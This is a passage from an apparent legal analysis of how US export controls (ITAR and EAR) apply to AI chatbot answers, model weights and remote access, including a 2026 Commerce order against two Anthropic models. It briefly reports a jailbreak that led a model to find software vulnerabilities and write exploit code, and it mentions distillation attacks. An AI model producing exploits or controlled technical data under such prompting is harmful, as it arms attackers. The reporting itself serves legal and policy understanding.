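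One good reply from developers is that the model has added no new fact, so there is nothing new to control. This works for a reading list or a table of published measurements. It is weaker for a production plan, because knowing which facts matter, in what order to use them and which published figures to ignore is itself information.

Neither exclusion for public information depends on whether the user could have assembled the answer without the model, although that is a reasonable consideration in judging how much harm the answer does. Similarly, many trade secrets remain secret even though an engineer with enough time could rediscover them. The usual reason for excluding public information is that controlling it would be futile, and that reason is weaker if assembling the answer would have taken a skilled team a year.

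The most persuasive reply is that the text does not limit which compilations it would cover. Textbooks and review articles select and organise public facts, often with great expertise. Neither definition states how many facts or how much effort would make a compilation controlled. The definition of public domain does not include the government's two conditions, purpose and expertise, and the Second Circuit refused to defer to the department's views where the regulation was clear. The word "seldom" gives little guidance to someone who needs to know, before publishing a review article, whether it is controlled.

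Even so, the absence of a limit doesn't show that every synthesis is excluded. The Second Circuit's distinction between form and content gives a rough but workable test. If an answer only places published facts side by side, it should stay in the public domain. If it derives a setting or resolves a conflict between sources in a way that changes how to make a listed article, it probably contains new technical data. The ordered set of sensor instructions lies between the two. An agency could plausibly argue that it contains new technical data, and a developer could plausibly argue that it doesn't.

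The synthesis argument is weaker under the EAR. In BIS's example of product X, only methods D and E were "required" technology. If method D appears in one paper and method E in another, putting both in one answer doesn't disclose either for the first time. BIS would have to show that the way of combining them was itself responsible for the performance, not just that the answer was a convenient compilation. That is possible, since two published methods may fail together until somebody finds the right sequence.

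Even if information counts as public, the ITAR's separate rules on defense services might still apply. In 2013 the State Department accepted that using publicly available information would not be a defense service under a definition it was then proposing, but in the same notice it said it intended to control some services that use no technical data at all. The question of whether combining public information can produce something restricted has also come up in court under nuclear secrecy law, in the 1979 case *United States v. Progressive*.

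### Answers without a source

A human author who relies on these exclusions can point to the published source, but a model's developer often can't, because the model keeps no record of which documents contributed to a given sentence. If asked for a reference, the model may give one that is wrong or invented.

To be confident that an ITAR exclusion applied, the developer would need to find an earlier publication of the same information, check that it appeared through one of the eight routes, and compare the technical content for changes. It can search for matching passages in its training data or on the web. A match with a library book would be good evidence, but finding no match proves little, because the same fact may appear elsewhere in different words, in a diagram or in another language. If the output combines information from several sources, the developer would have to trace each part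 and decide whether the connections between the parts were also public.

Information is easier to trace to its source when a system searches the web and quotes what it finds. But these systems tend to rely on websites, the kind of source whose status under the ITAR is least certain.

A developer cannot realistically do this checking in the seconds before a chatbot replies. Just Security's contributors describe a developer that cannot classify answers reliably in real time, cannot block whole technical fields without crippling its product, and risks breaking the law if it does neither. A filter can recognise that an answer concerns a military sensor far more easily than it can establish that the explanation is in a public library, so the exclusions that should remove most answers from consideration are hard to apply. A cautious developer may therefore withhold information that anyone could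 lawfully send to a foreign colleague in a book.

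## If a foreign user gets a controlled answer, who has exported it?

When a company runs its own closed model and a user abroad receives controlled information from it, the company is probably the exporter, because it operates the server that sends the text and decides who may open an account. But no regulation states this, and it is less clear who the exporter is when one firm builds the model, another hosts it and a third sells access. If someone runs an open model at home, the answer may have no exporter.

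### What counts as an export

Both regimes define an export first as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. The wording is nearly identical in ITAR section 120.50 (reproduced by the legislation database Lexaris) and EAR section 734.13 (published by the Bureau of Industry and Security).

A "release" is the disclosure of controlled information to a foreign person, either through that person's inspection of an item or through a spoken or written exchange. If the person is in the United States, the release is a deemed export, even though nothing crosses a border.

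The ITAR also treat performing a defense service for a foreign person as an export, whether in the United States or abroad. Tailored help with a listed radar could therefore be an export even if the foreign recipient is in Ohio.

The regimes differ on computer code. The EAR's deemed-export rule covers source code, the version that programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. In its 2016 rule on these definitions, the State Department refused a request to make the same exception in the ITAR.

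### One prompt and one reply

Suppose an engineer in São Paulo asks an American company's chatbot how to make the military version of the infrared sensor. The model, running on a server in Virginia, generates a reply containing unpublished production steps, and the server sends it to the engineer. The reply is an export because the company's server transmitted technical data out of the country, even though the model's weights stayed in Virginia.

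Giving a foreign user an account probably does not, by itself, release technical data. In September 2016 DDTC took the same position as BIS on potential access. Steptoe reports that DDTC confirmed technical data is released only when a foreign person actually accesses it. The chatbot may have been able to write out the production steps for months, but on this view the company released no technical data until somebody asked and the model replied. Whether access to the model could itself be an export is a separate question.

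Chatbots normally encrypt messages on the way to the user, and both regimes exclude some encrypted transfers from the definition of an export, but these exclusions are unlikely to help the company. The ITAR exclusion, in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, requires the intended recipient to be the sender, a U.S. person in the United States or someone otherwise authorised to have the data. ("U.S. persons" are citizens, permanent residents, protected persons such as refugees, and American organisations.) The EAR exclusion has no such condition, but it covers information only while it stays encrypted. Once a foreign user can read the text, it has been released, and causing a release requires the same authorisation as an export.

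### The case for naming the company

Under the EAR, as quoted by Just Security, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR don't define the term. The Law Reform Institute's paper argues that, for a closed model, the company that developed and deployed it best fits the role, because choosing the safeguards and being able to screen users and restrict access give it the necessary authority, even if its control is imperfect. The paper rejects the foreign user as the exporter because the user is the recipient whose access triggers the rules.

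The State Department's comments in 2016 support them. The department had proposed to treat giving physical access to technical data as an export, but dropped the proposal after objections. It added, however, that if a foreign person views the data as a result, whoever gave the access "is an exporter responsible for ITAR compliance". A company that opens an account for a foreign user is in a similar position to someone who lends a foreign visitor the key to a filing cabinet.

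A practical argument also supports treating the company as the exporter. In a rule published in 2000, BXA, as BIS was then called, defined the parties to an export so that somebody would always be clearly responsible for obtaining any licence. It noted that the exporter had generally been the seller, and the seller of a subscription chatbot is the company. If neither the company nor the user were the exporter, nobody would be responsible for the licence.

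### The case against

One can reasonably argue that the user determines what leaves the country and that the company only supplies a tool. The user chooses the subject, the level of detail and when to send the question. The company usually doesn't know what the reply contains. The owner of a filing cabinet can read the files before lending out the key, but a developer cannot list everything its model might write.

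BIS's advice on cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power over the internet, lends this argument some support. In January 2009 BIS advised a company that providing computing capacity is not itself subject to the EAR, and that the provider is not the exporter of transfers the user initiates (summarised in DeButts 2014). BIS also said that the provider need not ask about users' nationality, in a passage quoted by TIMEWELL, a Japanese company. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) criticised the idea that only the customer could be the exporter as somewhat at odds with normal export concepts.

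This advice gives a chatbot company little protection, though. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the provider is generally not the exporter of data that users place on the cloud and retrieve. That protection ends if the provider itself transmits technology to the user, according to the National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014). An engineer who receives a production method they never supplied is not retrieving their own data. The comparison with cloud storage works better if a user uploads a drawing and asks the model only to translate the labels, but it fails if the model improves the design. The advice also interprets only the EAR. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2013 that no other principal export agency had issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

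The company's ignorance bears more on how much it is to blame than on who exported the answer. A mail-order firm with an automated warehouse exports what it ships, even if no employee looks at the order. Unlike an AI developer, the firm knows what it sells, and that difference could matter a good deal when an agency decides how severely to treat a breach. But the developer's ignorance may not prevent civil liability, which generally does not require fault.

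### Could the user be responsible too?

Under the EAR, the foreign user may be more exposed than the Law Reform Institute's paper suggests. Section 734.15 requires authorisation for "any act causing the 'release'" of technology "to yourself or another person". A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a controlled production method seems to fit those words. The ITAR equivalent is narrower. It covers using passwords, decryption keys and similar "access information" to reach encrypted technical data, so it is hard to apply to a reply that did not exist until the model generated it.

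Holding the user responsible would not clear the company, because both could be in breach. The company's system composes the reply and sends it, which weakens any comparison the company might make between a jailbreak and a burglary, where the thief takes an existing document. In its 2016 comments on transfers within a foreign country, the State Department said that it assesses civil responsibility by the "relative culpability" of all the parties. The ITAR's definition of a "party to the export" includes end-users, so the department could assign some blame to a user without calling that user the exporter. An American agency will still find it much easier to penalise a company in California than an engineer in São Paulo.

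### When another company hosts the model

Suppose a software firm licenses a developer's model and offers a chatbot on servers rented from an American cloud company. The cloud company supplies only computing capacity, so it has the strongest case for relying on BIS's 2009 advice. The software firm is the most likely exporter because it opens the accounts and sends the replies.

The developer's responsibility depends on how much control it has kept. If every prompt passes through the developer's API, the developer can filter replies and cut users off, so it may share responsibility with the software firm. If it gave the firm a copy of the weights and takes no part in the conversations, it cannot control the replies. BXA's 2000 rule let the parties structure their transactions freely as long as someone was clearly responsible, so the contract between the firms could help settle who must obtain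 licences.

A cloud company that sells access to the model under its own name is a deployer as well as a host, and it loses most of the benefit of the 2009 advice. This matters particularly when the developer is foreign. The EAR usually cover information in the United States regardless of origin, and only a person in the United States can meet their definition of an exporter. If an American cloud company offers a Chinese developer's model to customers, and the model returns controlled technology to a user in Brazil, the cloud company is the only one of the three that meets that definition.

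### An open model on the user's own machine

If the engineer in São Paulo downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a personal computer, the answer never crosses a border. Nobody in the United States sends it or exchanges information with the engineer, so the answer is probably not an export, however sensitive it is. Any control would have to apply to the model, because the developer's only relevant act was to make the weights available.

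The rules are harder to apply when a foreign student in Ohio runs the same model on a laptop. The information is created inside the United States, which can make it subject to the EAR, and the student has arguably caused a "release" to themselves. On that reading, a foreign scientist might need a licence to see the result of their own calculation. BIS can hardly have intended this, and it makes more sense to read "release" as applying only to information that someone else already holds. If the student then emails a controlled method home, that is an ordinary export and the student is the exporter.

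### An American who forwards the answer

If the chatbot gives the sensor method to an American in Ohio, the company has exported nothing under either regime. If the American then forwards it to a colleague in Germany, the American has exported it. Unless an exemption applies, the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* requires a licence when a U.S. person discloses technical data to a foreign person, whether in person, by telephone or electronically.

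This is hard on the user, who may not know that text from a chatbot can be technical data. But the company did not decide where the text went next and normally cannot find out.

The State Department confirmed in 2016 that when a U.S. person abroad opens technical data stored in the United States, the data is exported to the country where that person is. An ITAR exemption can cover this if the traveller works for the government or directly for a U.S. person and takes suitable security precautions. Before relying on the exemption, the exporter must be confident that the traveller knows about the precautions and will follow them. A defence contractor can brief its engineer before a trip, but a chatbot company would rarely know that a user was travelling.

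### Nationality, location and destination

A foreign student in Ohio who gets the sensor method from a commercial chatbot receives a deemed export, and the company running the chatbot is again the likely exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts students, tourists and visiting scholars as foreign, but not green card holders (permanent residents) or protected persons. If the student's university runs the chatbot, the university may be the exporter instead. The ITAR exempt some disclosures by American universities to their foreign employees, but only to full-time regular employees who live permanently in the United States while employed and are not nationals of prohibited countries. Most students would not qualify, and an AI company could not use the exemption for its users.

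The two regimes also assign a deemed export to different countries. Under the EAR, the export goes to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while under the ITAR it goes to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Commenters asked the State Department to adopt the EAR's approach in 2016, but it refused, saying that the ITAR by design put stricter controls on fewer, more sensitive items.

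| Who receives the reply from a server in the United States | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen in Ohio | No export | No export |
| Iranian citizen with a green card, in Ohio | No export | No export |
| Canadian citizen, formerly Iranian, in Ohio | Deemed export to Canada and Iran | Deemed export to Canada |
| American citizen in Tokyo | Export to Japan, perhaps exempt | Export to Japan |

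The destination can decide whether the EAR require a licence. A provider applying these rules to each reply would therefore need to know its users' locations and status, and for the ITAR their past citizenships too. An IP address shows at most where a connection is located, and a virtual private network can disguise that. A payment card does not show citizenship, and neither identifies the person typing on a shared account. Even a passport check would not reveal a citizenship that the user had given up.

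*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic described a June 2026 order as requiring it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

The EAR do accept imperfect checks for certain encryption software. Making this software available online to people abroad counts as an export unless the provider takes adequate precautions. For some products, these include checking whether the requesting computer's address belongs to a foreign government, warning the recipient about export controls and requiring an acknowledgement. The general definition of an export has no such allowance, so a company that blocks suspicious addresses but still sends a controlled method to São Paulo has exported it. With a rule for chatbots like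 the one for encryption software, developers would know how much checking was enough.

### Employees and technology control plans

An AI company cannot plausibly claim not to know who its employees are. If a foreign researcher in California gets controlled information from an unreleased model, the employer is the obvious exporter because it both developed and deployed the model. Lawful immigration status does not remove this deemed-export exposure, as JD Supra points out. If the researcher works from an office in London, the reply is an ordinary export. The risk may be greater than with a public chatbot, because internal models can be more capable and may not yet have all their safeguards. Safety testers face it too. An article on Lawfare warns that the ITAR create difficulties even for informal discussions with foreign nationals about how a model could help someone weaponise a pathogen.

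The established way to manage this risk is a technology control plan, a set of measures to keep controlled information away from people not authorised to receive it. Universities, national laboratories and defence manufacturers already use such plans. The Law Reform Institute's paper recommends that an AI company's plan include logs of internal model use, personnel screening, information security, physical security, staff training and regular audits. According to the paper, this could substantially reduce the risk without excluding foreign researchers.

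A company would first have to identify the models and subjects most likely to produce controlled information, then work out which employees may receive it. Other staff could use a version of the model that filters those subjects, while authorised colleagues run the sensitive tests. The company could also apply for licences for employees who need the information. BIS's *Deemed Exports* notes that many deemed-export licences involve people doing scientific research.

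Under BIS's rules, one way for a company outside the United States to share controlled technology with an employee from a third country is to obtain a non-disclosure agreement and screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or a home there. The company must also have a technology security or clearance plan and keep screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer. These rules do not govern an American laboratory's staff in California, but the laboratory could sensibly borrow from them.

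Control plans work best when a company knows what it is protecting. A manufacturer can lock up a drawing, but an AI company may not know that its model can write a controlled method until an employee reads one. Logs help the company find such output afterwards, but they will also contain the controlled information, so the company must restrict who reviews them. If a filter fails and a foreign researcher reads a method that requires an export licence, the company has made an unlicensed export even if everyone followed the plan.

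## Can the government control the model itself as an export?

The government can probably control a model's weights as an export, because weights are information that a company can send abroad. Its power to stop foreigners from using a model that stays on American servers is much more doubtful. The Commerce Department first claimed that power in June 2026, in an order covering two models from Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

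### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to control models through a general regulation. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of the rule dealt with advanced chips, including caps on exports to particular countries. It also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The "E" indicates that BIS classified the weights as technology, not software.

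The entry left out published weights. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the practical reason is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights once they are public. The entry also covered only the weights, not the use of a model, so a foreign customer who sent prompts to a closed model in Virginia would not have needed a licence under the entry.

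BIS never enforced the entry. In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. The regulations stayed in place for another 18 months, though some later accounts treat the announcement as the repeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded them, effective November 19, 2026. The entry for weights therefore still existed when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but the department had already disavowed it and relied on other powers.

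### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

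At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This is a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for specified transactions. It takes effect immediately, and the company has no chance to comment first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip and equipment makers about particular Chinese customers, often before imposing a public restriction.

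The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Lutnick required an individual licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

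Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no details of that risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) connects the order to the jailbreak, which the company said essentially involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The public dispute was therefore about cyber capability, not weapons designs or other technical data that either model might have disclosed.

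The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including some of its own older and less capable ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order cut foreigners off from one source of a capability they could still get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported its position.

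On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on June 26. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use it too. Other foreign access to Mythos 5 still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

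On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that exports of the models, including deemed exports, no longer required a licence. Anthropic restored access the next day with a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

The withdrawal had conditions. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

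Legion then dropped its case, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful. Later that month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). BIS evidently still believes it can restrict the release of models, and other developers have to plan for that.

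### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for an item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk of its use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries. The order covered every country and every foreign person, including people with no connection to any army. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but call a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

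Commerce can partly justify the restriction by pointing to the risk of "diversion". For example, a Russian intelligence officer could use an account that someone else had opened in Canada, and Anthropic might never find out. That risk might justify a licence requirement for some countries outside the listed group. But it hardly explains a ban on a British engineer using the model in Anthropic's own office, and the same reasoning would allow a worldwide ban on almost any powerful online tool.

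Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act. It authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, such as informing a person that a licence is required, so using an is-informed letter was not a problem in itself. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

The section requires interagency review and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process for the models in a June 18 letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler later said that an is-informed letter does not necessarily go through the interagency process that a licence application does. That doesn't answer their question,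 because reviewing an application and identifying a new technology are separate steps. If Commerce skipped the review and notice required to identify a technology, a court could have set aside this part of the order without deciding anything about AI.

Both grounds also assume that export law can control the model itself. In the Mayer Brown lawyers' view, Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters cannot have had chatbots in mind. The definition also requires a link to some item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 was needed.

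An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. Such an order would have covered foreign employees with access to the weights and any copy that Anthropic or a business partner sent to a data centre abroad. It would not have affected an ordinary user in São Paulo, who never receives the weights, so it would not have achieved what Commerce wanted.

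The exclusion for published software looks like a weak defence for Anthropic, although the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the company might have used it to escape the order. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none could download it or pass on a copy. Anthropic would also have struggled to combine this defence with its better one, that users never received the model.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

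BIS's 2009 advice on cloud computing was the first of three advisory opinions on the subject. An advisory opinion is a letter interpreting the EAR for a particular applicant. The Mayer Brown lawyers note that companies widely rely on these three, and that all of them were still on the bureau's website when the Anthropic order was issued.

| Opinion | Facts | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Customers store data or run programs on a provider's computers | Providing the computing capacity is not subject to the EAR |
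| 2011 | A cloud provider's foreign IT staff can reach customers' controlled data | The provider needs no deemed export licences for those staff |
| 2014 | Foreign users run an application on an American server without downloading it | There is no export of the software |

The 2011 opinion follows from the 2009 one. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS reasoned that a provider that isn't the exporter of its customers' technology doesn't need licences for its staff either. This is little help to an AI company whose foreign staff work with its own weights, which are not a customer's data.

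The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considers a service much closer to a chatbot, in which a foreign user sends data to an American server, the application processes it, and the server returns the result. BIS found no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology". This reasoning suggests that letting foreign users query Fable 5 does not export the model, though some of its answers may be exports. The order took nearly the opposite approach, restricting the model without mentioning its answers.

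Commerce could try to argue that the opinions do not cover Anthropic, because BIS wrote them for particular facts. The applicant in 2009 had described a provider that could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and can monitor prompts. Commerce might also argue that a model is technology, not software, so the 2014 finding about software would not apply.

One practical objection to the cloud opinions predates chatbots. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that someone abroad who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were installed on their own computer. Where a program runs may therefore not matter much to a government worried about what foreigners can do with it. But export law regulates transfers, and a remote user still can't copy the program, study it or keep using it after the provider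 closes the account.

BIS's 2016 position on potential access creates another problem for Commerce. A Fable 5 user sees an answer, which does not reveal the model's weights, source code or design. The Harvard essay concludes that if showing a user an answer isn't a release, the deemed-export rule gave Commerce no authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of prompts and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what a model can do, giving that rival access begins to look like slowly transferring the model.

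The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to compiled object code, which is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It argues that access to a model should not become a deemed export merely because laborious copying is possible.

The comparison is useful but limited, because BIS excluded object code by an express rule and has written no such rule for models. The exclusion also applies only inside the United States, since sending a controlled program abroad is an export even in compiled form. A simpler objection is that distillation needs answers in bulk and produces new weights rather than a copy of the original ones. Distillation might justify limits on customers who send millions of prompts, but it doesn't show that a student who asks Fable 5 for help with an essay has received the model.

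### Controlling the model because of its answers

As a different basis for the order, Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as those needed to develop or use controlled cyberattack software, may themselves be technology. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It is also consistent with BIS's 2014 opinion.

The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick named the models rather than any outputs, and did not say which controlled items the outputs would help with. It adds that answers nobody has requested give only potential access to technology. Both objections are sound as criticism of the June letter, but Commerce could meet the first by writing a more specific letter, for example one requiring a licence for specified technology about a listed infrared sensor, whether an engineer or a chatbot supplied it.

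That kind of order would fit AI-generated weapons information better than it fitted the dispute over Fable 5, but it would still apply only to answers containing the specified technology. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that the company's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreign users. Rozenshtein describes this as a factual question on which the government and Anthropic disagreed. It would depend on how often controlled information got through and how much that information added to what users could find elsewhere. The government published no evidence on either point.

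Commerce could also write a rule for all developers. The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest ECCN 0Y521, a holding category that BIS can use for items not yet on the Commerce Control List. A published entry could set a technical threshold, so companies would know in advance which models needed a licence. Such a rule would be a sounder way to control weights, but it would not by itself make remote use an export.

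The government might also be able to control models through sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict certain transactions involving foreigners, and the Treasury Department has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", a limit that Legion invoked in its complaint.

### The Remote Access Security Act

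Congress has considered giving BIS the power Lutnick assumed he had. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but that version stalled in the Senate. Senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists it as still before the Senate Banking Committee. In late November 2026, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still described the Act as having passed only the House.

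A related measure, the AI Overwatch Act, may become law sooner. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. As described, those provisions concern access to chips, so they would not clearly cover a foreigner using an American chatbot.

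Critics of the June order treat the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that BIS lacks the power today. Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate bill, has said that BIS has no authority to require a licence when foreigners train models on American chips remotely. This supports the critics but is not conclusive, because a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the meaning of existing law, and legislators sometimes write a power into statute just to end an argument about it.

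If enacted, the Act would remove much of the difficulty over release. Its definition depends on where the item is, not on whether the user learns how it works, so it could cover a foreign student in Ohio using a server in Virginia. BIS would still have to treat the model as an item under its jurisdiction and write regulations specifying which models and users needed a licence. The Senate version mentions remote access for training models that could help someone design or use weapons of mass destruction.

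BIS restricts some remote use without treating it as an export. Under its November 2026 rule, a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This approach doesn't work for a closed model that never leaves the United States, because the licence applies to chips that cross a border.

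### Open weights

Weights that anyone can download from a public website are probably "published" under the EAR, and so outside the regulations. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it applies whether weights count as one or the other. The Diffusion Rule also excluded published weights from ECCN 4E091, and its rescission did not narrow the general exclusion.

The terms on which a developer releases model weights could affect whether they count as "published" under the EAR, which require published information to be available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Some developers forbid certain uses of their open weights, but that is not obviously a restriction on dissemination, so the weights may still count as published. A developer that forbade users to share copies, or gave the weights only to approved researchers, would have a much weaker claim that the weights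 were published.

Model weights in the United States are subject to the EAR until the developer posts them publicly. No control list entry covers weights, so most exports of them need no licence, except those to restricted recipients or for restricted uses. BIS could try to stop a planned release by sending the developer an is-informed letter. The developer would reply that the EAR let people publish without permission, and that the regulations stop applying to the weights once they are posted. BIS might answer that posting the weights is itself the export it has forbidden. No court appears to have resolved that conflict, and the order would also face a First Amendment challenge as a prior restraint.

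BIS could reduce the uncertainty by writing an exception for published weights, like the existing ones for encryption software and firearm files.

The ITAR give developers less protection, because they do not list posting on a public website as a way for information to enter the public domain. This may never matter for a general-purpose model, since its weights are not normally directly related to a defense article. But if a contractor trained a model specifically to guide a missile, its weights could be technical data, and posting them online could be an unlicensed export.

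One could also argue that posting a general-purpose model releases whatever controlled information users can extract from it. Under the EAR, this argument tends to be self-defeating. If making an answer extractable counts as disclosing it, the developer has disclosed it to the whole public, which looks like publication. Otherwise, the developer has disclosed nothing until somebody runs the model. The argument poses more risk to developers under the ITAR, where disclosing technical data to everyone does not necessarily put it in the public domain.

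An is-informed letter under section 744.22 can control only items subject to the EAR, and model weights are no longer subject to the EAR once they are published. Some controls on people remain. BIS explained in its 2009 cloud opinion that the rules on supporting weapons programmes can apply to a service even when the item involved is outside the EAR. An American who knowingly helped a foreign biological weapons programme set up an open model could therefore need a licence for that help, even though the programme could download the model without one.

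If a company trains an open model further on confidential production data and keeps the new weights to itself, those weights do not count as published just because the original model was, and they remain subject to the EAR. An American company that runs an open model for foreign customers can also export controlled information through the model's answers.

The government can also restrict the chips that large models need. BIS cited both the training and the running of advanced models as reasons for its November 2026 rule on data centres. But the rule concerns significant volumes of computing power, so it would not stop someone from using a computer they already own to run a small open model they have downloaded.

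## What is Restricted Data, and why is it secret from the moment it exists?

Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is all data on three nuclear subjects, except what the government has declassified. No official has to review or stamp the information, so on the usual interpretation a physicist's new bomb calculation becomes Restricted Data as soon as it is written down. Unlike export law, the Act has no exclusion for information that is already public. People still disagree about whether Congress meant to cover work that private individuals do without government data, and no appeals court appears to have settled the point.

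### The definition

Section 2014(y) of title 42 of the U.S. Code defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category under section 2162. The definition does not mention who created the data, who owns it or how many people already know it.

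*The Public Health and Welfare*, title 42 of the U.S. Code, defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as, or help develop, a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The definition excludes any separable part that carries or propels the device, so information about a missile's engine would normally fall under the ITAR instead. "Design" covers drawings and specifications, the information in them, and the research data behind that information, so a laboratory measurement could count even if nobody has drawn a weapon.

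"Concerning" is a loose word, and without the exception for declassified data the definition would cover an ordinary textbook on power stations.

### Why Congress wrote it in 1946

Nuclear secrecy in the United States began with scientists. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began urging colleagues in February 1939 to hold back papers on nuclear fission because he feared that Nazi Germany would use them. A government committee on uranium showed no interest in imposing controls, so in June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a system for screening papers before journals published them. One withheld paper reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and ignored graphite for the rest of the war.

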